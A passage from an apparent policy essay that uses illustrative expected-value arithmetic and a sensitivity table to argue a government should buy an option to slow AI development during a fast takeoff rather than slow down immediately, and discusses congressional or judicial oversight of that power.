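which is above zero if p, the chance of a fast takeoff, is more than about 41 per cent. A government that only buys the option waits for a warning. If the warning comes in time in 60 per cent of fast takeoffs and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal worlds, the average gain is

p × 0.6 × 150 − (1 − p) × 0.05 × 100 − 2,

and this is above zero if p is more than about 7 per cent. The threshold is much lower because the government suffers the 100-unit loss in only one normal world in 20. If it can buy the option, it should slow down immediately only if p is above about 61 per cent.

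Almost all of the 5 to 40 per cent range defended earlier therefore supports buying the option to slow down, but the range doesn't support an immediate slowdown. The figures are invented, but the real difference in cost could be even larger. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the $1.7 trillion loss in the earlier calculation is more than 170 times that. Winter and Bullock's argument that preparation is cheap applies to buying the option, not to using it.

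The option is less attractive if some of these assumptions are wrong, as the table shows.

| Policy and assumption | Worth its cost if p is above |
|---|---|
| Buy the option, as described | 7% |
| Buy it, but China agrees to slow down only a third of the time | 12% |
| Buy it, but false alarms start a slowdown in 30% of normal worlds | 27% |
| Buy it, but the warning comes in time in only 10% of fast takeoffs | 35% |
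| Slow down now | 41% |

China's likely reluctance makes surprisingly little difference, because a government that cannot reach an agreement also avoids the harm of a mistaken slowdown. The other two changes reflect the familiar objections that officials will misuse any power they have and that a clear warning may never come. If warnings rarely came in time, the option to slow down would be worth little more than the equipment.

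A government could reduce the risk of misuse by building the equipment without giving any official the power to use it. But legislators would then have to pass a law during the crisis, when they might have only months. Kokotajlo suggests creating the power in advance and having a congressional committee or the Supreme Court oversee the president's decisions. That would be slower than a presidential order, but much faster than writing a new law.
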